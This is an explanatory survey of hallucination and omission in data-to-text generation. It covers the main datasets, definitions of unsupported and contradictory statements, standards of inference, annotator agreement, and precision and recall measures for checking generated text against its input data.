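# Hallucination in data-to-text generation: what it is, how it is measured, and why fluency and BLEU do not capture it

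## How systems write text from structured data

Data-to-text generation is the automatic production of natural-language text from structured input, such as a table, a set of records or a graph. The input can come from a database, a spreadsheet or a simulation (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, 2018). These systems make two basic errors. They hallucinate when they state something the input data do not support, and they omit when they leave out something the task required.

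*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) describes weather forecasts as the typical application and also mentions product descriptions for catalogues with millions of items. Sports and financial reports also have a long history in the field. Karen Kukich's 1983 report generator, for example, wrote stock-market summaries from price data. In a trial reported in *The promising potential of vision language models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the Shipping Forecast, the British Met Office's bulletin for ships, directly from gridded weather data encoded as video.

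People who read such text usually cannot see the data behind it. A sailor listening to the Shipping Forecast on the radio cannot compare the announced wind with the grid of values, and if a product description wrongly says that a television has a USB port, the shopper finds out only after delivery. *AFDBench* (2026) starts from the observation that large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, invent numerical values in high-stakes weather text. The benchmark pairs 7,732 expert forecast discussions from 13 offices of the US National Weather Service with forecast data.

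### Records, triples and reference texts

A table is made up of records. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) give each record a type, an entity and a value, such as "points", "Russell Westbrook" and "50". The table below shows some statistics from a basketball game that Puduppully and colleagues use as their example. Each cell to the right of a team's name is one record.

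| Team | Wins | Losses | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacers | 4 | 6 | 99 | 40 | 17 |
| Celtics | 5 | 4 | 105 | 47 | 22 |

A sports writer's report of this game begins "The Boston Celtics defeated the host Indiana Pacers 105-99". Most of that clause comes from six records: the city, name and points of each team. The word "host" comes from another entry, which marks players as home or visiting. "Defeated" is not in the data; the writer inferred it from the two scores. The sentence also gives the arena and the day of the week, which are not in the columns above.

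The unit of a graph is the triple, written subject | relation | object. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, give an example about an astronaut and a Space Shuttle flight:

- Susan Helms | mission | STS 78
- STS 78 | operator | NASA

One sentence for these two triples is "Susan Helms participated in mission STS 78 operated by NASA." The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, so the writer can attach the second fact with the participle "operated". Two separate facts about Helms, such as her birthplace and occupation, would more naturally become two clauses joined by "and".

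A reference text is a text paired with the input data, usually written by a person. Models learn from reference texts during training, and many scores are based on how closely a system's output resembles the reference text.

### Who decides what to say

Older systems divided the work among modules. Puduppully and colleagues describe a pipeline in which a content planner selected and arranged facts, a sentence planner assigned them to sentences and chose words, and a surface realiser produced the final text. Wiseman and colleagues reduce this to two questions, "what to say", which is content selection, and "how to say it". Datasets differ considerably in how much content selection they leave to the system, and this determines what can count as an omission.

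In WebNLG, the text must express every part of the input, which is a set of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia. Gardent and colleagues obtained the reference texts from paid online crowdworkers, who first wrote sentences for single triples and then merged them into texts for larger sets. Five other workers judged each merged text, and one of their three questions was whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". Three negative answers to any one question disqualified a text, and this step removed 8.7% of the corpus. Gardent and colleagues released 21,855 pairs of data and text. Later versions differ in size. The 2020 training set has 13,211 distinct sets of triples in 16 subject categories, according to *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (2020).

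The E2E dataset, which covers restaurants, nearly follows the same rule. Each input lists three to eight attributes, such as name, type of food and price range. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports 51,426 reference texts for 6,039 inputs. Crowdworkers wrote the texts. For a fifth of the dataset, they worked from a picture with icons on a map, because pictures had led to more natural wording in an earlier study.

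The reference texts in E2E do not always express every attribute in the data, although researchers often treat the task as requiring this. The organisers asked workers to express every attribute but did not penalise them for skipping one. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser examined 50 pairs of data and text for *The E2E Dataset* (2017) and found that 22% of the texts omitted information and 18% added some. One text about a restaurant called Loch Fyne mentions wine and cheese, which are not in its data. A system that expresses all the attributes and nothing else therefore follows the instructions more closely than many of the workers whose texts it learns from.

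Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio from 728,321 Wikipedia biographies, pairing each article's infobox, the table of facts about the person, with the article's first sentence. The system has to choose which of the table's facts to include. No one wrote these sentences to describe the infobox. On average the sentence has 26 words and the table 53, and only nine or ten of the sentence's words also occur in the table. Gardent and colleagues checked 50 of the pairs by hand and found none in which the data and text matched.

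RotoWire poses a much harder selection problem. It contains about 4,900 reports of professional basketball games, written by professional writers for fantasy-basketball players, who care mainly about statistics. The average game has 628 records and the average report has 337 words, so most records are left out. The input doesn't mark which records are important, so a system has to learn from the reports that a 23-point game is worth mentioning and a reserve player's two rebounds are not.

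*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset with over 120,000 training examples, each with a Wikipedia table in which an annotator has highlighted certain cells. The system must write one sentence about those cells. The median table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted. The task is a compromise in that the highlighting fixes the topic of the sentence but leaves the wording, and some of the planning, to the system.

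The ToTTo reference texts started as real Wikipedia sentences. One said that a sprinter had won a German under-23 title and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. The annotator highlighted the table cells that supported the sentence, deleted the mention of the under-23 title because it was not in the table, and replaced "she" with a name. The result was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Across the dataset, deletion cut the average sentence from 26.6 words to 15.9, so the tables did not support a large part of the original text. Annotators chose cells fairly consistently, and all three highlighted exactly the same ones in 74% of cases in the development set.

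### Templates, fine-tuned models and prompted models

A template is a sentence with gaps to fill with data. Wiseman and colleagues built a small template-based generator for RotoWire. It writes a sentence about the result, then one for each of the six highest scorers, in which a player "scored" so many points "to go with" so many rebounds. For Isaiah Thomas of the Celtics in the game above, it would produce a correct but slightly odd sentence giving him 23 points to go with 0 rebounds. The sports writer mentioned his five assists instead of his rebounds.

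A template's gaps are filled from the data, so it cannot give Thomas a twenty-fourth point unless the data or the code contain a mistake. Its fixed words can still be false. The same generator ends every report by saying that one team will next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks while the other travels to face the Bulls, whichever teams have just played. Wiseman and colleagues used an automatic extractor to compare facts in the generated reports with the game's records. About 99% matched for the template, against about 72% for their best neural model. However, the extractor looked for players, teams and their figures, so a closing sentence without figures would hardly affect the result.

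Larger rule-based programs work on the same principle. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write such programs in Python for the WebNLG categories. A typical program, about 168 lines long, groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and refines the clause into a sentence. The finished program runs without a language model.

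A fine-tuned model is a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of general text and then trains further on pairs of data and reference text. (Earlier models, such as that of Lebret and colleagues, learned from the pairs alone.) It reads the input as a string. For a graph, the usual method is to write the triples one after another, with a marker before each subject, relation and object. The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a search procedure selects a likely continuation, and the process repeats until the text is complete. For a text of *T* words, *w*₁ to *w*_T, the probability of the whole is the product of these steps:

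$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid \text{data}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\ \text{data})$$

Training adjusts the network to give the words of the reference texts a higher probability. The network conditions its predictions on the input data, which make some words more likely and others less likely but rule none out. Many models can also copy words directly from the input, which helps with rare names, but they can still choose any other word in the vocabulary at every step.

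Lebret and colleagues give the example of Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist, plant pathologist and computer scientist whose infobox did not state an occupation directly. The simplest of their table-based models copied his name and dates from the infobox, then described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. It used the table mainly to keep track of the words it had just written. Because nothing there indicated a profession, it continued with the most common occupation on Wikipedia for someone who has died. A version that also used all the fields and words of the table produced "british computer scientist". This answer is correct, but it was also an inference, based on better evidence.

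A prompted language model is not trained on the dataset. The user gives it instructions, the data and often a few worked examples. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) first used a prompt that only asked for text generated from the graph. With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sometimes treated the markers as names and wrote about an "Entity H", or added comments on its own answer. They then switched to a longer prompt that explains the format, asks for all triples in one coherent paragraph and forbids lists and commentary. They also included three examples from the training set whose graphs resembled the input, because scores in preliminary tests rose with up to three examples and fell with more. The prompt does not explicitly tell the model to leave out facts that are missing from the triples.

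The model still writes one word after another, as in the formula, but it has learned patterns from a far wider range of text than any single dataset. This helps it handle unfamiliar relations, but also gives it more unsupported details to add. Some of the outputs that Priyanka and colleagues collected turned the relation "language" into "official language" and "largest city" into "county seat". These are natural things to write about a place, but they don't follow from the data.

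Templates are much safer than the alternatives, but someone has to write the rules for each new domain, and the resulting text can sound less natural. In the E2E challenge competition, Dušek and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the outputs of 20 submitted systems and a baseline. Neural systems dominated the ranking for naturalness, where two systems that used templates mined from the training texts came last. Judgements of overall quality were more mixed, and a system with handcrafted templates finished in the second-best group.

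Lango and Dušek compared all three approaches on 100 inputs from WebNLG, with six language-processing experts as annotators. The experts found facts that the data didn't support in 40% of the texts from BART (a fine-tuned model), 5% of those from Llama 3.3 (a prompted model), and none of those from the rule-based program. With a sample this small, the program's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. BART is also an old model, so its result is probably a poor guide to fine-tuning in general. The program left out facts in 6% of its texts, the same share as Llama.

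## What counts as hallucination

A statement in a generated text is usually considered a hallucination if the input data do not support it. Lango and Dušek's experts applied this definition when they marked unsupported facts. Because only the input data matter, a true statement can be a hallucination, and a false statement that correctly repeats a mistake in the data is not one.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use a slightly wider definition that also covers tasks such as translation and dialogue. They define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They add that people tolerate very little of it in data-to-text generation but rather more in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural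 Language Generation Models*, developed a procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources, which human annotators use to judge whether a source supports a text. They tried it on four datasets, one of them for table-to-text generation.

### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Some hallucinations conflict with the data. These are contradictions. Others are unsupported additions, which the data neither state nor rule out. The difference is easiest to see in the logical notation of van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*. Write *D* for the data, *c* for a statement in the text, and *D* ⊨ *c* for "*c* follows from *D*", which means that *c* cannot be false if the data are true. For consistent data there are three possibilities:

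- *D* ⊨ *c*: the data support the statement.
- *D* ⊨ not-*c*: the statement is a contradiction.
- Neither follows: the statement is an unsupported addition.

Suppose the data give a temperature above 22 °C. "The temperature is above 21 °C" follows from this, although it is less informative. "Below 22 °C" is a contradiction. "Above 23 °C" and "below 25 °C" might each be true or false, so they are unsupported additions. A program that only looked for the number 22 in the text would accept the contradiction and reject the supported statement.

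If the source data is consistent, a text that contradicts itself must contain at least one hallucination, because the data cannot support both statements. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a medical summary that reports no family history of bowel issues but also a father with colon cancer. Without seeing the source, a reader can tell that something is wrong but not which statement is false.

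Whether a statement conflicts with the data often depends on an assumption that the data do not contain. In another of van Deemter's examples, the input describes a cheap restaurant with Italian food. "Vegetarian Italian restaurant" is an unsupported addition, and "Norwegian restaurant" is a contradiction. Calling it a contradiction assumes that a restaurant has only one cuisine. If the database listed only each restaurant's main cuisine, "Norwegian" would be an unsupported addition too. Similarly, a second date of birth for an astronaut conflicts with the first, but a second space mission usually doesn't.

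In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gave their annotators a short description of a phone, the Nokia 3310, to illustrate the kinds of error. The data list three colours and a display size for the phone.

| Part of the text | Input data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "produced in Finland" | nothing about production | not checkable |
| "320x320 display" | 320x240 pixels | incorrect |
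| "available in black color" | black, blue, grey | misleading |
| a remark that the data seem incomplete | not applicable | other |

"Incorrect" means a contradiction, and "not checkable" means an unsupported addition. "Other" covers problems such as bad grammar, repetition and irrelevant remarks. The misleading statement is harder to classify because Kasner and Dušek describe semantic errors in general as information that the input data do not support, and the data do support the claim that the phone comes in black.

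The categories can also be hard to tell apart. Llama 2, one of the models in the study, wrote in a weather forecast that the rain would last three hours. The forecast data came in three-hour steps, which is probably where the figure came from. A human annotator marked the phrase as not checkable, while GPT-4, the second annotator, marked it as misleading. "Not checkable" seems the better label, since a rainfall total for a three-hour period doesn't show how long it rained.

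Neither category is always more harmful than the other. Reiter points out that wrongly reporting that a patient was vomiting could lead to bad treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be preferable to one that hallucinates less but does more damage. We can use the definition to identify errors, but judging how serious they are requires knowledge of the application.

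### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic ones. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a basketball report. The report gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18-4, which is an intrinsic hallucination because the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses. It also says that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which is extrinsic because the table has nothing about recent form.

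The survey cites *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) as one source for these terms, but that study of news summaries defined them differently. It classified hallucinations by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it.

The two schemes often agree, but not always. One summary in the study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed the phrase as intrinsic because the article mentioned both Khan and the office of mayor. But the article did not rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so the phrase is extrinsic under the survey's definition. Another summary called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues classed this as extrinsic because "Nigel" is not in the article, even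 though it contradicts the name the article gives.

The same thing can happen with triples. The two in the previous section link Susan Helms to the mission STS 78 and the mission to its operator, NASA. The sentence "Susan Helms was a NASA employee" combines two names from the data, but the data neither establish the claim nor rule it out. The error is therefore intrinsic if classified by where its content comes from, but extrinsic if classified by whether the data contradict it.

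The term "extrinsic hallucination" has at least one further use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) notes that HalluLens, a set of benchmarks for language models, measures extrinsic hallucination against the data a model was trained on. The rates of extrinsic hallucination reported in two papers may therefore measure quite different things.

Liu and colleagues propose a narrower definition of hallucination. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, such as a document, a database or the real world, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. The Nokia's display size is therefore a hallucination, but "produced in Finland" is one only if the evaluator declares the data to be a complete description of the phone.

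This has the advantage of forcing people to state their assumptions. But in data-to-text generation, leaving out claims that can't be checked would hide a large class of errors. In Kasner and Dušek's study, the descriptions that models wrote from small knowledge graphs averaged about one uncheckable statement each, and only about a tenth as many incorrect ones.

### Hard cases

"Produced in Finland" would still be a hallucination even if every Nokia 3310 came from a Finnish factory. For summarization, Maynez and colleagues argued for a more tolerant standard, accepting additions that improve the summary and are factual given both the document and background knowledge. For example, one of their models correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. The journalist who wrote the original summary had added the same date.

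In their own study, trained annotators examined summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The models dated from 2020 or earlier, and the share would probably be lower now because today's models store far more factual knowledge. But a person who has only the data still cannot tell the true additions from the false ones. It is more practical to mark every addition as unsupported and then look up the ones that seem worth keeping.

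An age computed from the dates in a table is supported if those dates allow only one answer. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) uses the WikiBio table of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer who was born on December 22, 1965 and died on July 14, 2005. Subtracting the years gives 40, but Dahlquist died before his birthday that year, at 39. The table includes his age in brackets, but without it the two dates would still support "died aged 39" and contradict "died aged 40". If the table gave only 1965 for the birth, either age would be possible, and a text that chose one would contain an unsupported addition.

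Relation names cause more trouble than arithmetic. Suppose a triple links a footballer to a team by the relation "club". The natural English is "plays for", which implies that the footballer still plays for that team. If the database keeps the last club of retired players, the sentence can be false even though the triple is correct. The word "club" does not show whether the link is current, though the dataset's documentation might.

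*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) reports a similar case. A model received a triple that gave a person's field as neurology and wrote that the person was a neurologist. A second language model checking the texts marked this as an error, and the researchers agreed that someone who works in neurology is not necessarily a neurologist. Yet their checking instructions allowed "X is located in Y" for the relation "country", which also goes slightly beyond the label. That inference is safe for a castle but could be wrong for a person or a company.

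Kasner and Dušek noticed that when a record gave a number without a unit, models supplied one. A wind speed of 6 could mean metres per second or kilometres per hour, so a text that states either unit adds a fact that is not in the record. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units to the data.

That leaves statements that are supported but misleading, like the one about the black Nokia. Reiter describes a basketball report in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter thinks any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. Van Deemter's analysis similarly requires a check to consider what a sentence implies in context. Context can also show that a sentence is not a hallucination. Readers understand "wall-to-wall sunshine" in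 a forecast to mean continuous sunshine, so the weather data don't need to mention walls to support it.

These cases fit the definition if what a text implies counts as part of what it states. The report then claims that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, and the product description claims that black is the only colour, and both claims contradict the data. But readers have to agree on what a text implies, and they do not always agree even on what its words mean. In a study that Reiter cites, readers disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was an error, because some took the frontcourt to be three players and others two. Kasner and Dušek's separate label is a reasonable compromise, because it marks misleading statements without mixing them up with claims that have no basis in the data.

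### How much inference to allow

Whether several of these cases count as hallucination depends on how far a text may go beyond the exact content of the data. Under a strict standard, the text may reword the data but not draw conclusions from them. A lenient standard also allows whatever a reader could reasonably infer from the data.

Researchers sometimes use both a lenient and a strict standard in the same study. Dhingra and colleagues use a lenient definition, under which a table entails any information one can reasonably infer from it. But they told crowdworkers comparing pairs of generated sentences to penalise anything not contained in the table, "even if it is true/valuable information". Kochelka and colleagues instructed their models not to infer, assume or embellish anything, but their instructions for checking the texts allowed any wording with the same meaning.

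The main argument for strictness is that a plausible inference and a bad guess can come from the same process, as with the right and wrong occupations that Lebret and colleagues' models gave Frederick Parker-Rhodes. A lenient annotator has to decide how much evidence is enough, and may lack the knowledge to do so. A reader who commented on Reiter's article gave a medical example. If a patient's record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary may add that the patient depends on insulin, but with type 2 it may add this only if the record includes it. An annotator without medical training could easily accept the addition in both cases.

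Taken literally, though, the strict standard rules out much of what makes a text useful. The basketball report in the previous section could not say that the Celtics "defeat" the Pacers, because the table has only the two scores. A restaurant with low prices could not be called "affordable". Even simple rewording requires some judgement. For example, van Deemter asks whether a temperature above 22 °C is enough for "a warm day".

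The same article shows how a lenient standard can become a different test. In a pilot study, domain experts applied the logical analysis to advertisements. Some advertisements contained details that were very likely given the data but not certain, and others praised a venue's "amazing atmosphere". The researchers encouraged the experts to overlook the praise because a dissatisfied customer would find it hard to prove false in court. The article acknowledges that this checks the text against the real world and no longer against the input.

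A workable position between the two standards is to allow conclusions that are certain, given the data and some agreed background rules. If *B* stands for these rules, the test becomes

$$D \cup B \models c$$

Under the strict standard, *B* contains only the meanings of words. If *B* also includes arithmetic, the calendar and the rules of basketball, a text can state ages and winners. The lenient standard also adds what is usually true and accepts conclusions that are only probable.

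*B* should not include facts about the particular people or things in the data. If it included the locations of Nokia's factories, "produced in Finland" would count as supported whenever it was true, and support would mean the same thing as truth. General rules alone seem about right for match reports and forecasts. For medical records, an expert would have to write the rules down.

Without such rules, annotators disagree a good deal. Dhingra and colleagues showed WikiBio tables and their reference texts to three workers each and asked whether the reference contained only information that one could infer from the table. By majority vote, 38% of the references did. (Gardent and colleagues, who found no matching pairs among 50, were presumably also looking for references that expressed everything in the table.) The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.30. This statistic compares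 the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.30 is conventionally called "fair". If individual workers answered "yes" about as often as the majority did, two of them would agree by chance on about 53% of the references. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 67% and disagreed on roughly one reference in three. Dhingra and colleagues found that some of the disagreement was about what one can reasonably infer, so part of it probably comes from the standard itself rather than careless work.

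### Support and truth

Text that the data support is usually also true, so it is hard to tell whether a model is following the data or the facts. The difference shows when the data are wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article that misnames Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the article but false, and changing it to "1989" would make the summary true but unfaithful.

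Kochelka and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They started from questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge, which native speakers had written from Wikipedia, and used a language model to turn them into triples. This gave 1,023 factual inputs of one to nine triples each. They also made 912 counterfactual inputs, by replacing subjects and objects with random others of the same type, such as one date with another, and 912 fictional inputs, which used invented names.

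Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then used all the inputs to write texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters. Their instructions were to use only the information in the triples and to keep every number and date exactly as given. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5.

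If models tend to follow their own knowledge, they should do worse when the data conflict with it, and they did slightly worse. On the 912 inputs that existed in all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. Before rounding, the fictional average was 0.030 points below the factual one, and the counterfactual average was 0.049 points below it. A difference of 0.049 is equivalent to about one text in twenty losing a single point. It was statistically significant, but Kochelka and colleagues consider it too small to separate from bias in the judge, and the difference was 0.177 with another judge model.

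The rating also covers more than hallucination, since a text loses points for omissions and for being in the wrong language. The language of the text affected the rating much more than whether the data were true. Average faithfulness fell from 4.87 in English to 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, which the smaller models could barely write.

The models may not have had enough knowledge of these local facts to detect errors in the data. When asked to classify the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right only 54% of the time. The researchers also compared scores by each model's own classifications. The two large models scored 4.94 on inputs they had classified as factual and 4.92 on those they had classified as counterfactual. The medium-sized models scored slightly higher on inputs they had classified as counterfactual, and only the small models showed a clear drop, from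 3.88 to 3.44. These comparisons are less reliable than the matched ones because each group contains different inputs, but they give little reason to think that larger models routinely override data they classify as counterfactual.

But such cases do occur, and an average can hide them. One counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous defeat of the Bohemian Protestants near Prague, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but still a hallucination because it contradicts the input. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl on the grounds that Kryl had not yet been born.

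Tiny Aya, one of the small models, made a different kind of error. Its input gave Austria the short name "PIENAP". The model did not use this name and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe, adding details that are true but not supported by the input.

### Should a system correct its data?

Many readers of an encyclopedia entry would welcome the correction to 1620, because they want the date of the battle rather than an accurate copy of a typing error. In Liu and colleagues' terms, these readers have a conflict policy under which real-world facts override the database, so under that policy 1620 is not a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions, but they would not accept this correction, because they also required a summary to be factual with respect to the document.

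Most data-to-text systems should still follow the data when it conflicts with the model's knowledge. If the model silently corrects a mistake, the mistake stays in the database, where it will affect every other use of the record, and the person responsible for the data never hears of it. The model may also be wrong. In Kochelka and colleagues' classification test, the smallest models did no better than chance. Some of the errors were only confusions between invented names and altered facts, but the results are still a poor basis for letting a model override a database.

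The problem is worse for typical applications such as match reports, forecasts and product descriptions, because their data are newer than anything in a model's training. If a footballer changed teams last week, a model that relies on its training will "correct" the new club to the old one. A reader without the data could not tell this error from the correction to 1620.

Telling a model to prioritize the data may not change much. Kochelka and colleagues repeated their experiment with an added instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. The average score worsened by only 0.012 points, and nearly half the texts were identical to the earlier ones.

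It would serve users better to keep 2013 in the text and report separately that the date looks wrong, so a person can check it. The experiment did not test this, because its prompts asked only for the sentences and the added instruction explicitly ruled out disclaimers.

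## Omission, and the trade-off between saying too much and too little

A model could leave out a doubtful date instead of correcting it. The text would then contain no hallucination, but it would contain an omission if the task required the date. Whether a missing fact counts as an omission therefore depends on the task as well as the data.

WebNLG requires the text to express every input triple. Given the two triples about Susan Helms and the mission STS 78, the sentence "Susan Helms participated in mission STS 78" agrees with the data but omits NASA. Kochelka and colleagues also prompted models not to leave out any fact. In a RotoWire match report, by contrast, skipping minor statistics is good selection, but skipping the final score is an omission.

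*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used language models to mark errors in texts from several domains, and defined omission differently for different tasks. Any missing fact counted as an omission in descriptions of entities from Wikidata, a knowledge base related to Wikipedia, while only missing important content counted in ice-hockey reports and weather forecasts. Forecasts need something like this looser rule because their input data averaged about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it leaves the judge to decide what is important.

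### Why one error count is not enough

A text that makes few claims has few chances to hallucinate. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had annotators mark the errors in 21 basketball reports from neural systems, and they found 418, or about 20 per report. The categories were wrong numbers, wrong names, other wrong words, phrases that mislead in context, statements too difficult to check, and other mistakes. None of these covers omission, so a system could reduce its count to zero by reporting only the final score. Thomson and Reiter aimed to measure accuracy, not completeness. They mention that the Pyramid method, used to evaluate summaries, has the opposite limitation because it checks whether expected content is present but doesn't look for mistakes in the rest.

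Adding omissions to the same count would not help much, because two invented facts would count the same as two missing ones. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) instead had annotators count factual errors, hallucinations and missed information separately in each text. These correspond roughly to contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions.

Looking only at errors, and not at coverage, can lead to the wrong choice of training data. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on different datasets and had it write texts in new domains. In some of the simpler domains, the model trained on E2E had error counts competitive with those of the model trained on WebNLG, but its coverage was substantially lower.

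### Precision and recall over facts

Precision and recall are two scores that separate these problems. Precision is the share of what the text says that is correct, and recall is the share of what it should have said that it says correctly. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, calculate both from four kinds of unit, which for a graph are triples:

- A correct unit is in the data, and the text expresses it accurately.
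- An incorrect unit is in the data, but the text gets one of its three parts wrong or swaps subject and object.
- An omitted unit is in the data but not in the text.
- An extra unit is in the text but not in the data.

In XQDT a fine-tuned language model assigns these labels, and it finds extra units the hardest to identify. If *C*, *I*, *O* and *E* are the numbers of correct, incorrect, omitted and extra units, then

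$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+I+E} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+I+O}$$

Their example has five triples about Marie Curie, which give her birthplace (Warsaw), year of birth (1867), field (radioactivity), discovery (radium) and year of death (1934). The text gets the year of birth, the field and the discovery right. It gives her birthplace as Krakow, which is one incorrect unit, and it omits the year of death. It also says that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Both statements are true, but neither is in the data, so they are extra units. With three correct units, one incorrect, one omitted and two extra, the scores are

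$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{3+1+2} = 0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{3+1+1} = 0.60$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or 0.55. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. A text that stated only the discovery of radium would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, but the F1 score would be 0.33.

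The incorrect birthplace lowers both scores because it appears in both denominators but in neither numerator. The text made a claim about her birthplace and the claim was wrong, which lowers precision. The reader also never learns that she was born in Warsaw, which lowers recall. Putting the two formulas into the harmonic mean and simplifying gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + 2I + O + E}$$

An incorrect unit therefore counts twice, while an omitted or extra unit counts once. The table shows how changes to the Marie Curie text would affect its scores.

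| Change to the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| remove the birthplace | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| remove Paris and Pierre Curie | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| add the year of death | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| change Krakow to Warsaw | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Omitting the birthplace seems better than getting it wrong, but giving omissions and additions the same weight is harder to justify in general. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, says that unfaithful statements are arguably more harmful than missing information. That is plausible for biographies, but a medical summary that leaves out an allergy could do as much damage as one that invents a symptom.

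If the data list Paris as the capital of France and the text names Berlin as the capital of Germany, two parts of the triple differ, so Efimov-Zhang and colleagues class the triple as omitted rather than incorrect. This distinction may look arbitrary, but it does not affect the scores, provided that the statement about Berlin counts as an extra unit. One omitted unit and one extra unit add one to each denominator, as a single incorrect unit does.

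A greater limitation is that a triple gets no partial credit. Giving Curie's year of birth as 1868 would be penalized as heavily as 1768, and Efimov-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators may be more lenient. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) gives some near misses a separate label. Its annotators marked an entity as distorted rather than omitted if the text misspelled a name, gave only part of it or used the wrong unit of measurement.

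### When only some facts are required

The recall formula treats every unit of the data as required. This suits WebNLG but not RotoWire, where an excellent report that used 60 of a game's 628 records would have a recall of about 0.10. For such tasks, someone first has to decide which facts the text should include.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, checked generated explanations of Formula 1 race strategy against timing data. Fixed rules extracted the relevant facts about each decision from the data, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres, which tyres the team fitted and where the driver finished. A language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data.

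Six prompted models wrote explanations in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score, 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower precision of 0.82 but a recall of 0.84, and its F1 score of 0.83 was the highest. Grok led the next model in precision by only 0.001, which makes the reversal less dramatic, and in English it had the best F1 score. Still, the rankings by precision and F1 differed in every language, and also when most of the same models wrote weather forecasts.

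When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported, their average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. The reason is unclear. Low recall can also result from measurement errors. In Santillana's runs, some claim extractions failed and were counted as zero, which temporarily reversed a ranking.

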